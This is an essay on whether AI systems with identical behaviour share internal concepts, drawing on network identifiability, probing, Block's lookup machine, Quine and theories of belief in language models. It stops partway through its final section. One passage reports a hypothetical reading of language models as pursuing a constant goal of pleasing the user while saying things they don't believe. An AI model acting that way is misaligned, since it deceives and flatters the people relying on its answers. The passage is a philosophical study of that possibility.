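# Whether AI systems with identical behaviour share the same internal concepts

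## What would it mean for two AI systems to share a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large table of numbers, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Two such networks can give the same answers to the same questions even though their numbers are very different. Do they share concepts? For example, do both have the concept of a lemon, or only one, or neither? Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have all worked on versions of this question, but they often mean different things by "concept", "representation" or "the same".

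### Inside a trained network

A network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. A photograph goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and a sentence as a series of codes for pieces of words. One or more hidden layers, each a row of simple units, sit between the input and the output. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, in most networks, applies a further step to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, which change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

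Training usually starts from random weights and changes them to reduce an objective, a formula for how far the outputs are from the desired ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies about the simplest network that has a hidden layer, with an input x, hidden activations h = W₁x, and an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. Its objective is the average squared gap between output and target. This measures only the outputs, so it doesn't specify what the hidden layer should hold.

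Suppose two tiny networks sort lemons from limes. A camera gives each fruit two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how yellow it is and one for how long. In Network A, one hidden unit copies the yellowness, the other copies the length, and the output adds them. In Network B, one hidden unit holds the sum and the other holds yellowness minus length; the output copies the sum and gives the difference a weight of zero. Both networks classify fruit that scores above 1 as lemons and the rest as limes.

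| Fruit | Yellowness, length | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 1.6, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Lime | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.6 |

### Four grades of identical behaviour

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same outputs to the same inputs, but this definition doesn't specify which inputs. People also use "identical behaviour" to mean something weaker, and one can ask for something stronger.

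In the weak sense, identical behaviour means an equal test score. Two networks that each classify 90 of 100 images correctly may get a different ten wrong, and so disagree on 20. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical-image classifiers in sets of fifty that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their set. Yet with one network design and blood-cell images, the fifty models disagreed on 1.2% of the samples, and with another design and breast ultrasounds, they disagreed on 50%. Calling the ultrasound scores equal is generous, because accuracies on that task varied by up to 16% within a single set, even though the statistical test could not separate them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally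 Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites further evidence from D'Amour and colleagues, whose predictors had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently under stress tests.

A stricter standard requires the same output on every item in a finite set, such as a test set or all the training data. Suppose every fruit in the training data had equal scores for yellowness and length. A network that doubled the yellowness score and ignored length would then match A and B on all of it. But for a round, yellowish fruit (yellowness 0.6, length 0.1), it would give 1.2 where they give 0.7, and so sort the fruit into the other crate. Braun and colleagues prove more generally, for their linear networks, that a perfect fit to the training data does not determine how a network responds to changes in any direction in which those data never vary. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity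 of Neural Network Models*, add that high agreement on a set may only mean that its items were easy, and that differences tend to be larger on inputs unlike the training data.

Two networks can also behave identically in the sense that they give the same output on every possible input, which makes them the same mathematical function. A and B meet this standard, as a line of algebra confirms. Testing cannot establish this for networks of realistic size, because there are too many possible inputs. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. In practice, we know that two large networks compute the same function because someone made one from the other through a change that provably doesn't affect the outputs.

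Even this leaves out how the systems behave after being damaged or trained further. Deleting A's yellowness unit leaves scores that still separate long fruit from short (0.7 for the lemon, 0.4 for the lime), but no fruit now scores above 1, so A classifies every fruit as a lime. Deleting B's sum unit makes every fruit score zero. Braun and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment on networks with 1,024 hidden units that classify handwritten digits. They rewrote the trained networks in ways that exactly preserve the outputs (rescaling units, duplicating them, adding idle ones) and then added random noise to the weights. Errors rose faster in the rewritten networks than in the originals, to varying degrees.

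Further training can pull equivalent networks apart as well. B's idle unit has an outgoing weight of zero, but the next correction will change that weight in proportion to the unit's activation. How B learns from its next mistake therefore depends on a number that has made no difference to anything B has done so far. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) turns a related fact into a technique: the algorithm moves the weights to a place where the training objective has the same value but a steeper slope, and carries on from there. (An equal value of the objective is a weaker guarantee than equal outputs, so this is a cousin of the fruit case and not an instance of it.)

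Whether two networks could have different concepts depends on how closely their behaviour matches. If they merely have equal scores, they may well group different things together, so it would not be surprising if their concepts differed. If they agree on a finite set of inputs, a difference in concepts could still show up on an input nobody has tried. If they agree on all inputs, anyone who thinks their concepts differ has to point to something inside the networks, or to their history or surroundings. Equal responses to training and damage would also rule out many of the internal differences. B does not respond to training and damage as A does, though a copy of A with its hidden units listed in the other order would.

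### Vehicle, content and conception

The written word "lemon" is a string of five letters that stands for a fruit. Philosophers call the string the vehicle and what it represents the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers who study the insides of networks blur the two when they use the word "feature", which sometimes means a direction among the activations and sometimes what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters for comparing systems because a difference in vehicle doesn't show a difference in content. A and B have different vehicles for the same fruit (0.9 and 0.7 in one, 1.6 and 0.2 in the other), just as English and Italian have different words for it, "lemon" and "limone".

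Two representations have the same content, in the sense used here, if they refer to the same thing, even if the systems that use them associate different information with it. Suppose a patient types "I have a headache" to a medical chatbot, and assume that the chatbot has the concept of a headache, though philosophers dispute whether a system that handles only text could. The patient knows how a headache feels and perhaps little else. The chatbot has never had a headache but may have a textbook's worth of information about causes, warning signs and treatments. These bodies of information are their conceptions of headaches, and they hardly overlap. The patient and the chatbot can still share the concept, because both refer to headaches. Some philosophers hold that two systems don't share a concept if their conceptions differ too much, but they can't require much similarity. If every difference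 in conception made a difference in concept, a doctor and a patient could not even disagree about headaches, because they would be talking about different things.

To count as a concept, an internal state with content must also be reusable. The standard form of this condition is Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982), under which a thinker who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, anyone who can think that the lemon is bruised and the lime is ripe can also think that the lime is bruised and the lemon is ripe. Elisabeth Camp later pointed out that a system might meet this condition weakly, by forming new combinations only when something in front of it prompts them, or more fully, by forming them unprompted. Either way, the condition concerns the range of thoughts open to a system, not how the vehicles fit together, so two systems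 could both satisfy it and have quite different internal structures.

By this standard, the fruit sorters have no concepts. Each has a state that goes up for lemons but can't use that state in any other thought. The sorters can still illustrate what it means for internal states to match, and any claim about shared concepts in larger systems has to build on that.

### Information that is present and information in use

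To find out what information a network's activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the activations and predicts some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier steps that no later step uses.

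Network B shows how easily this happens. Half the sum of its two hidden activations equals the yellowness of the fruit (for the lemon, (1.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.9), so a probe for yellowness would score perfectly. Yet B's output depends on yellowness only as part of the sum it computes, and one of the two units the probe uses has no effect on the output. Neuroscientists have long called the general problem "decoding from the retina", which *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. If each stage of processing works only on the output of the stage before it, then anything that can be decoded from a late stage can also be decoded from an earlier one, given a powerful enough decoder. An object's identity can in that sense be decoded from the retina's signals, but this doesn't show that the retina recognises objects.

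To find out whether a system uses some information, researchers can change its internal state and observe the effect. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a well-known case by Li and colleagues, in which a network predicts legal moves in a board game from a transcript of the moves so far. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different position and left the transcript unchanged, the predicted moves shifted to fit the new position. This is much better evidence that the network uses the position than the probe's result. Interventions still have limits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region in a finch's brain disrupts its singing, but if the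 region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. An intervention can therefore show that a component matters without showing what it does.

This gap between carrying and using information underlies two senses of the word "representation". In machine learning, it commonly means any pattern of activations in a hidden layer. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, trace this sense to the weak requirement that the state depend statistically on something in the world, and note that a person's heart rate would then represent their level of excitement. Philosophers usually require more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to count as a representation: the state carries information about something, the system can use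 that information, using it enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for a person who navigates by it, but not for a person who can only use it to mop up milk, even though the map carries the same information in both cases.

In the philosophical sense, a representation can also be wrong. Suppose that a state in someone's brain responds to faces and also to electrical sockets that look a bit like faces. If representing is just carrying information, the state represents "face or socket" and can hardly be wrong. The response to a socket counts as a mistake only if the state's function is to help find people. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion, along with information and use. Baker and colleagues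 decline to rank the two senses because each serves a kind of research, which seems fair. But the sense that requires only carrying information is too weak for concepts, because a person who has the concept of a lemon can still mistake a lime for one.

### Same geometry, same mechanism, same reference

One can now ask in three different ways whether A and B have "the same" thing inside, and the answers come apart.

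One way is to look at which inputs a network treats as similar, that is, at the distances between its activations for different fruits. The lemon and the lime in the table lie about 0.76 apart in A and 1.08 apart in B. The ratio is √2, and it is √2 for every other pair of fruits as well, because B's hidden layer is A's turned, mirrored and enlarged. Apart from scale, then, the two have the same representational geometry. (How to make such comparisons between networks with thousands of units is a subject in itself.)

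Their mechanisms differ. A keeps yellowness and length separate until the output, while B combines them at the first step. Raising either of A's hidden activations by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, but raising B's difference unit by the same amount doesn't change it. Representations can also change while the mechanism stays the same. Multiplying the weights into B's difference unit by ten increases the distance between its representations of lemon and lime from 1.08 to 4.12, but the steps that produce the output don't change. At a coarse enough level of description, A and B do the same thing, since both add yellowness to length. Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the true one and that the right choice depends on what one wants to explain. If so, a claim that two systems share a mechanism has to specify the level.

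Whether two systems' states refer to the same thing is a separate question from whether the systems share a geometry or mechanism. Suppose A was trained in a packing house that handles lemons and limes, and B in one that handles limes and small citrons, a different fruit that gives the same camera readings as lemons. On theories that tie a state's content to what training shaped it to track, a high score in A is about lemons and a high score in B is about citrons, even if training left the two systems with identical weights. If both packing houses had handled lemons instead, and B's idle unit were stretched as before, the systems would differ in geometry and mechanism, but on the same theories a high score would be about lemons in both.

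## Could behaviour alone settle which concepts a system has?

According to some philosophical theories, two systems that behave identically have the same beliefs. Having a belief requires having the relevant concepts, so a system that believes that lemons are sour must have the concept of a lemon. If one of these theories is true, then two systems that would behave identically on all possible inputs have the same concepts, at least if they are in the same surroundings.

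### Reading beliefs off behaviour

Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Suppose a woman goes to the fridge and opens the bottom drawer. She may want a lemon and believe the lemons are there, or she may want a beer and believe someone hid it under the lemons. An interpreter has to assign the belief and the desire together, then check whether they fit what she does next. On this view, she has the concept of a lemon if the best overall assignment includes beliefs about lemons.

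Dispositionalism, a closely related view, holds that to believe there is a lemon in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as if there were one, for example by looking there when a recipe calls for a lemon, saying yes if someone asks, and being surprised if there isn't one. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes private reactions, such as feeling surprised or silently drawing a conclusion. If two systems both print "I'm surprised" but only one feels surprise, they don't have all the same dispositions in his sense. Only a version restricted to outward behaviour would guarantee that behaviourally equivalent systems share their beliefs.

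The philosopher Ned Block rejects the idea that a system's internal workings can be ignored, but one of his examples shows its appeal. In it, we meet Martians who behave just like us. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Then psychologists discover that Martian minds work differently from ours, as if a designer had made other engineering choices. For example, one species might reason directly with sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

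### Block's lookup machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improves the idea, because human judges are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, mostly by spotting words like "father" and returning a stock response, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. So Block drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He calls it a capacity because an intelligent being might be paralysed or might prefer to play dumb.

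This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and other actors could show pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block answers by describing a machine that looks up its replies in a store of conversations. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. A huge team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, the machine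 finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. In a tidier variant, the programmers store a tree with a single reply to each remark and a new branch for everything the judge might say next.

Block considers the objection that the table would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If we arbitrarily assume that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, though not all would be sensible conversations. The table, arranged as a tree, is smaller because it branches only at the judge's 50 sentences, but it still has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

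| Exchanges (a remark and a reply) | Possible strings | Branches of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 6 | 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even the tree would outgrow it by the sixth exchange.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that no capacity for sensible replies guarantees intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He rules out only one way of working, in which a trivial procedure runs over an enormous memory. Intelligent beings could still work in different ways from one another, so the Martians could still be intelligent. Block also thinks the argument extends beyond typed conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver pictures made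 of black and white dots. In a limited time, such eyes can deliver only finitely many sequences of pictures, so a robot could in principle look up its movements too.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine raises the same problem for concepts. It could chat about lemons for an hour. The word "lemon" occurs in many entries on its tape, but nothing in the machine connects them, so changing one entry would leave every other remark about lemons unchanged. The machine therefore has no reusable representation of lemons, and so no concept of a lemon in the sense used here, although someone judging by the conversation alone would say that it had one.

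### Is the machine a fair counterexample?

*The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers often describe the case as a decisive objection to the Turing test, but there are several replies.

The obvious objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. Block answers that he needs only a logical possibility, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a coherent counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This seems right, but it limits what the case can show about real systems. If a real system converses sensibly for an hour on any topic, it can't be looking up whole conversations, so its behaviour is evidence of some other process. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls possible memorisation the best argument against such tests. To apply to real systems, though, the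 argument needs a machine that can manage without a complete table. Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with some ELIZA-style tricks, which might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and ramble. But nobody has shown that such a hybrid could reply sensibly to everything, and McDermott (2013) insists in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the table be exhaustive and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks.

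One could instead change the definition to exclude the table. Block reports that Dennett, a leading interpretationist, favoured requiring a system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the work must not multiply with every step of the task. But this is a condition on how the system works, so, as Block points out, anyone who adds it has given up the claim that behaviour settles the matter.

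Another reply is that the machine doesn't behave like a person, because it can't continue a conversation past an hour. It matches a person over conversations of up to an hour, but not over all possible inputs. Block responds that the programmers can store longer conversations, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A behaviourist can't answer that a person would carry on if freed from death, boredom and a finite memory, because that answer requires a theory of which parts of the mind produce conversation and which only interfere with it, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to assume such a theory.

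The reply isn't available for many AI systems, because they accept only inputs of a fixed size. A table with one row for each possible greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels would compute exactly the same function as a network that classifies those pictures, and nobody could tell the two apart by trying a longer input. They would still respond differently to damage. Deleting a row from the table affects the answer to one picture, while deleting a unit from the network may affect the answers to many. A dispositionalist could count this as a difference in dispositions, but it shows up only when somebody alters the system's internals.

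Block agrees that the machine's conversation displays the intelligence of the people who made it. If the machine makes a clever pun, then one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Other artificial systems could have intelligence of their own. If designers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the solutions it then found would be its own. But authorship can't fully explain why Block's machine lacks intelligence. He adds that the same machine would be just as stupid if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary.

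McDermott disputes this. He sets aside tables that sentient beings made by acting out all the replies, and he allows that a computer model of a human mind might have mental states. He argues that if an automatic procedure, like those that make ordinary programs run faster, turned a model with a mind into the table, we should be willing to say that the table has a mind too. But the difficulty of saying at which step the mind would have disappeared doesn't show that it survived. Removing enough grains from a heap of sand gets rid of the heap, even though it is hard to say which grain makes the difference.

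### When several sets of concepts fit

Lookup tables aside, behaviour might fit more than one set of concepts. W. V. Quine gave the classic argument in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated, and hears them say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two always occur together. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but only if she already knows which of their expressions means "the same as". If she translates that expression as "part of the same animal as", the people's answers fit the theory that they are talking about rabbit parts. She can keep either translation if she makes enough adjustments to her other translations. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which one is correct,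 and called this the indeterminacy of translation.

If two chatbots give identical outputs to all inputs, any interpretation that fits the behaviour of one also fits the other, so Quine's argument gives no reason to think that their concepts differ. But it does cast doubt on whether their behaviour determines a single set of concepts for them to share. One interpreter could credit both with the concept of a lemon, another could credit both with the concept of an undetached lemon part, and a third could credit one chatbot with the first concept and the other with the second. Davidson accepted some of this and thought it harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where different numbers record the same facts. On his view, there is no further fact about their concepts on which the chatbots could differ. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about which concept each chatbot has needs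 something besides behaviour to determine it. Most people would choose the simpler interpretation, but they would then be relying on simplicity as well as behaviour.

Quine's problem differs from the more familiar one that behaviour underdetermines mechanism. *The Problem of Other AI Minds* (Babic and Wilson, 2026) points out that any pattern of inputs and outputs is compatible with indefinitely many internal architectures. The outputs of fruit sorters A and B, for example, leave open a fact that someone could find by looking inside the network. Quine thought that even a speaker's brain would not settle the translation.

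### What this means for language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict the next piece of a text. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether such models have beliefs and desires. On interpretationism, one of two theories they consider, a model has them only if its behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. Models used as coding agents provide some evidence of this stability, since they split a large job into smaller ones, write and test the code, and revise the plan when it fails. But small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

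Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two rival interpretations of the same outputs. Each conversation may create a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. Neither interpretation is as contrived as Quine's talk of undetached rabbit parts. Further tests might favour one of them, and they propose checking whether a model's strategies in games stay the same as the prompts vary. For now, an interpretationist can't say with much confidence what any given model believes.

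The other theory is representationalism, which philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended. On this view, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: the states carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection in training. They leave open whether these states guide behaviour reliably enough to be beliefs.

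They also reject the idea that models merely memorise, as a practical version of Block's machine would. Like Yetman, they treat the choice between representation and "stochastic table look-up" as a question about which algorithm a model runs. Part of their evidence comes from the Othello network described earlier. The game has four possible opening moves. When researchers trained a network only on games that began with three of them, it did equally well on games that began with the fourth, which a table of the training games would not have contained.

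If representationalism is right, two models with the same outputs could have different beliefs, or one could have beliefs and the other none. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) defends a similar view about intelligence. He criticises a report in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4, a language model, many tasks inspired by psychology and found "sparks" of general intelligence in its answers. When a child passes such a test, psychologists already have reasons to think that the child's brain works much like an adult's. The same holds to a lesser degree for a crow that bends a straw to get at food. Psychologists lack such background reasons for a language model, which has also trained on a vast amount of internet text, so an equally good answer from it is weaker evidence of intelligence.

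More fundamentally, Grzankowski cares about the process because he thinks an intelligent system must handle its internal symbols at least partly because of what they mean. He borrows Dretske's account of representation, a form of teleosemantics. On this account, a state comes to represent fruit, for example, when learning gives it control over reaching because it indicates that fruit is present. Outputs alone won't reveal whether a network contains such states. He therefore recommends inner interpretability, the study of a network's weights and activations to find out what they represent and which algorithms they carry out.

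One of his examples, Clever Hans, supports his argument less than it seems to. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reading unintentional cues from people who knew the answers. Investigators discovered this through more behavioural tests, with and without blinkers and with questioners who didn't know the answers. The example shows that a few tests can mislead, but it takes a case like Block's to suggest that even all possible tests could. Still, nobody can run all possible tests on a language model, and examining its internals may reveal a trick that the tests missed.

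### How closely must the insides match?

If the process matters, we still have to say how similar two processes must be. This is a problem for functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Functionalists object that behaviourists attribute mental properties to things that lack them, which Block calls "liberalism" in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Functionalists can exclude the lookup machine by requiring the right internal states, but they then have to say at which level of detail two systems must match to have the same mental states. This is known as the problem of grain.

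Like the fruit sorters, two minds can match at a coarse level of description and differ at a finer one. If sharing a mental state requires a match down to individual neurons, no two people share any, because no two brains have the same wiring. If it requires only the same inputs and outputs, Block's machine can match Aunt Bertha. The Martian example seems to call for a level in between, but it is hard to say which. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is. McDermott's gradual transformation raises the same problem, because each small change to the program preserves its workings at some level of detail.

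Different mental properties may also depend on different levels of detail in a system. Two systems might share the concept of a lemon as long as each has a reusable state that refers to lemons. Consciousness might depend on much finer details of how a system works, or on what it is made of. If so, two systems could share every concept even if only one of them were conscious.

Babic and Wilson argue that we can't tell whether present-day AI systems or their near descendants are conscious. Behaviour like ours supports a claim of consciousness only if it plausibly has the same cause. If a hidden puppeteer were moving someone's limbs, the movements wouldn't be evidence of that person's feelings. Similarly, developers train language models to produce humanlike text by a process quite unlike the way people learn to talk. A match in functional organisation wouldn't be enough either. The evidence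 linking certain functions to consciousness comes from humans and other animals, in which neural tissue carries out those functions, so it doesn't show that the functions would be enough without the tissue. Neuroscientists do allow for some differences in tissue structure when they compare the mammalian cortex with the bird pallium, a brain region that may do similar work, but that comparison is still between brains.

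Babic and Wilson are also pessimistic about whether anyone can discover the functional organisation of a large network. They seem too pessimistic, because the methods they examine either change the network's inputs or fit a simpler model to what the network does, and neither is the same as changing an activation inside the network and observing the effect. Their argument about neural tissue would still stand even if researchers could map a network completely. They do not conclude that AI systems are not conscious, since a lack of good evidence for consciousness doesn't show that consciousness is absent. They expect the uncertainty to extend to questions about moral status.

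But consciousness may not be the only thing that matters morally. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one prominent view, satisfying a being's desires can benefit it and frustrating them can harm it, though having desires may not be enough. If interpretationism is true, two systems that behave identically have the same desires, and so the same claim to moral consideration based on those desires. If representationalism is true, one of them might have desires while the other only behaves as if it does.

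## Does computing the same function require the same internal representation?

If having a concept depends on having the right internal state, as representationalists think, then it matters how much a system's behaviour reveals about its internal states. Mathematicians can work out exactly how much for some kinds of network. They call a property of a network identifiable if the function the network computes determines it, up to a stated class of harmless changes such as reordering the hidden units. How much is identifiable depends heavily on the kind of network.

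### Rewriting a linear network

Take the linear network from the first section, y = W₂W₁x, with hidden activations h = W₁x. Choose any matrix Q that has an inverse, which means any way of mixing and stretching the hidden activations that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Now replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations change from h to Qh, but the output is

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

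The second layer cancels the change to the first, so every input gives the same output as before. With 1,000 hidden units, Q has a million entries, and almost any choice of them leaves the outputs unchanged.

The fruit sorters are an example of this, where the matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns A into B. This Q preserves the geometry apart from scale, but most choices of Q distort it. Suppose Network C has W₁ = W₂ = I, the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. Network D has W₁ = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first number by ten and divides the second by ten, and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), which undoes this, so both networks return their input.

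| Input | Hidden units of C | Hidden units of D | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1) |

We can compare two hidden states by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In C, the hidden state for (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the states for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In D, the cosines are about 1.00 and 0.01. If the two inputs were yellowness and length, someone who saw only D's hidden layer might think D just detects yellowness, although it returns the length just as accurately.

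### Which solutions leave the geometry free

Braun and colleagues work out every hidden-layer representation that a two-layer linear network can have when it fits its training data as well as possible. They distinguish four classes of solution. A general solution only has to fit the data. A least-squares solution must also minimize the sum of the squared entries of the combined map W₂W₁, so it ignores any direction in which the training inputs never vary. A minimum-representation solution keeps the hidden activations and the output weights small, and a minimum-weight solution keeps the weights in both layers small.

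General and least-squares solutions leave the hidden geometry almost arbitrary. To show this, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a tree of categories. They chose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still places every item correctly in the tree, but the distances between its hidden states carry no information about the tree.

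In both minimum-weight and minimum-representation solutions, the data determine the hidden layer's geometry up to rotation and reflection. In a minimum-representation solution, items that are close in the tree are close in the hidden layer. In a minimum-weight solution, the geometry also reflects how similar the inputs are. The same task can therefore produce two different geometries, depending on whether the network minimizes the size of its weights or of its representations.

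C and D fit this scheme. The squared weights of C add up to 4, the least possible for a network of this design that returns its two inputs. Rotating C's hidden layer (and undoing the rotation in the next layer) keeps the total at 4 and leaves every cosine unchanged. Stretching the hidden layer to get D raises the total to about 200 and changes some of the cosines.

Neuroscientists have found that in several species, the neural activity evoked by a stimulus drifts over time. Braun and colleagues simulated something similar by moving a network at random among solutions to the same task. A linear decoder they had trained on the initial hidden states soon failed, even though the network's performance never changed. Such drift therefore need not mean that an animal is forgetting or learning anything.

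### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Brains and trained networks often have representations that reflect the structure of the task, even though many other hidden layers would compute the same function. Better generalisation doesn't explain this in these linear networks, because the error on new data depends only on the outputs, and so only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Robustness to input noise doesn't explain it either, because such noise also affects the outputs only through W₂W₁. Robustness favours a small product but places no further condition on the two factors. A network could therefore generalise and tolerate input noise as well as possible even if its hidden representation didn't reflect the structure of the task.

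Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. Suppose we add 0.01 to the weight between the second input and the second hidden unit. In C this weight goes from 1 to 1.01, so the input (0, 1) produces 1.01 in the second output. In D it goes from 0.1 to 0.11, and the next layer multiplies by ten, so the output is 1.1, an error ten times as large. The route through D's other hidden unit is equally sensitive, but in the second layer. Adding 0.01 to its incoming weight of 10 has little effect (10.01 × 0.1 = 1.001), but adding 0.01 to its outgoing weight of 0.1 also gives 1.1.

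Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, when the noise in the two layers has suitable relative sizes, the expected error rises with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights. Minimum-representation solutions have the smallest such sum by definition, so they are the most robust to this noise, and their geometry reflects the task. This might explain why different systems arrive at similar representations, since synapses are noisy and many training methods penalise large weights. But computing the same function doesn't by itself produce the similarity, which would instead come from the properties of those systems and how they developed.

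### What changes in a nonlinear network

Most networks apply a nonlinear step to each hidden unit, which rules out most choices of Q. Suppose two hidden units receive totals of 1 and −1, and the step turns negative values into zero, leaving 1 and 0. If we first mix the totals with the matrix that turned fruit sorter A into B, we get 0 and 2, which the step doesn't change. Undoing the mixture then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so mixing no longer preserves the result. Stretching still works, because multiplying a number by ten before this step has the same effect as multiplying it by ten afterwards. If C and D both used the step, they would still compute the same function as each other, and the cosines in the example above would stay the same.

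Braun and colleagues rewrote the digit-classifying networks described earlier without changing their outputs at all, and produced a hidden geometry that no longer reflected the task. In a separate demonstration, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together the activations resembled a picture of two elephants. There they kept only the network's chosen digit the same for each training image, which is a much weaker condition than computing the same function.

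The noise results also resembled those for linear networks. Among the exact rewrites, only the one that altered weights in directions where the training images never vary made the networks more sensitive to input noise, and it didn't affect their sensitivity to weight noise. Still, the simulations covered only one two-layer design and one well-known set of images. The researchers also made the peculiar networks deliberately, starting from a network trained from small initial weights whose geometry did reflect the task. The simulations therefore show that strange representations are possible in nonlinear networks, but not that ordinary training produces them. There is no complete account of the possible solutions for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, like the one for linear networks.

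### When the function determines the weights

A theorem that Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 points the other way. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states it for a network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

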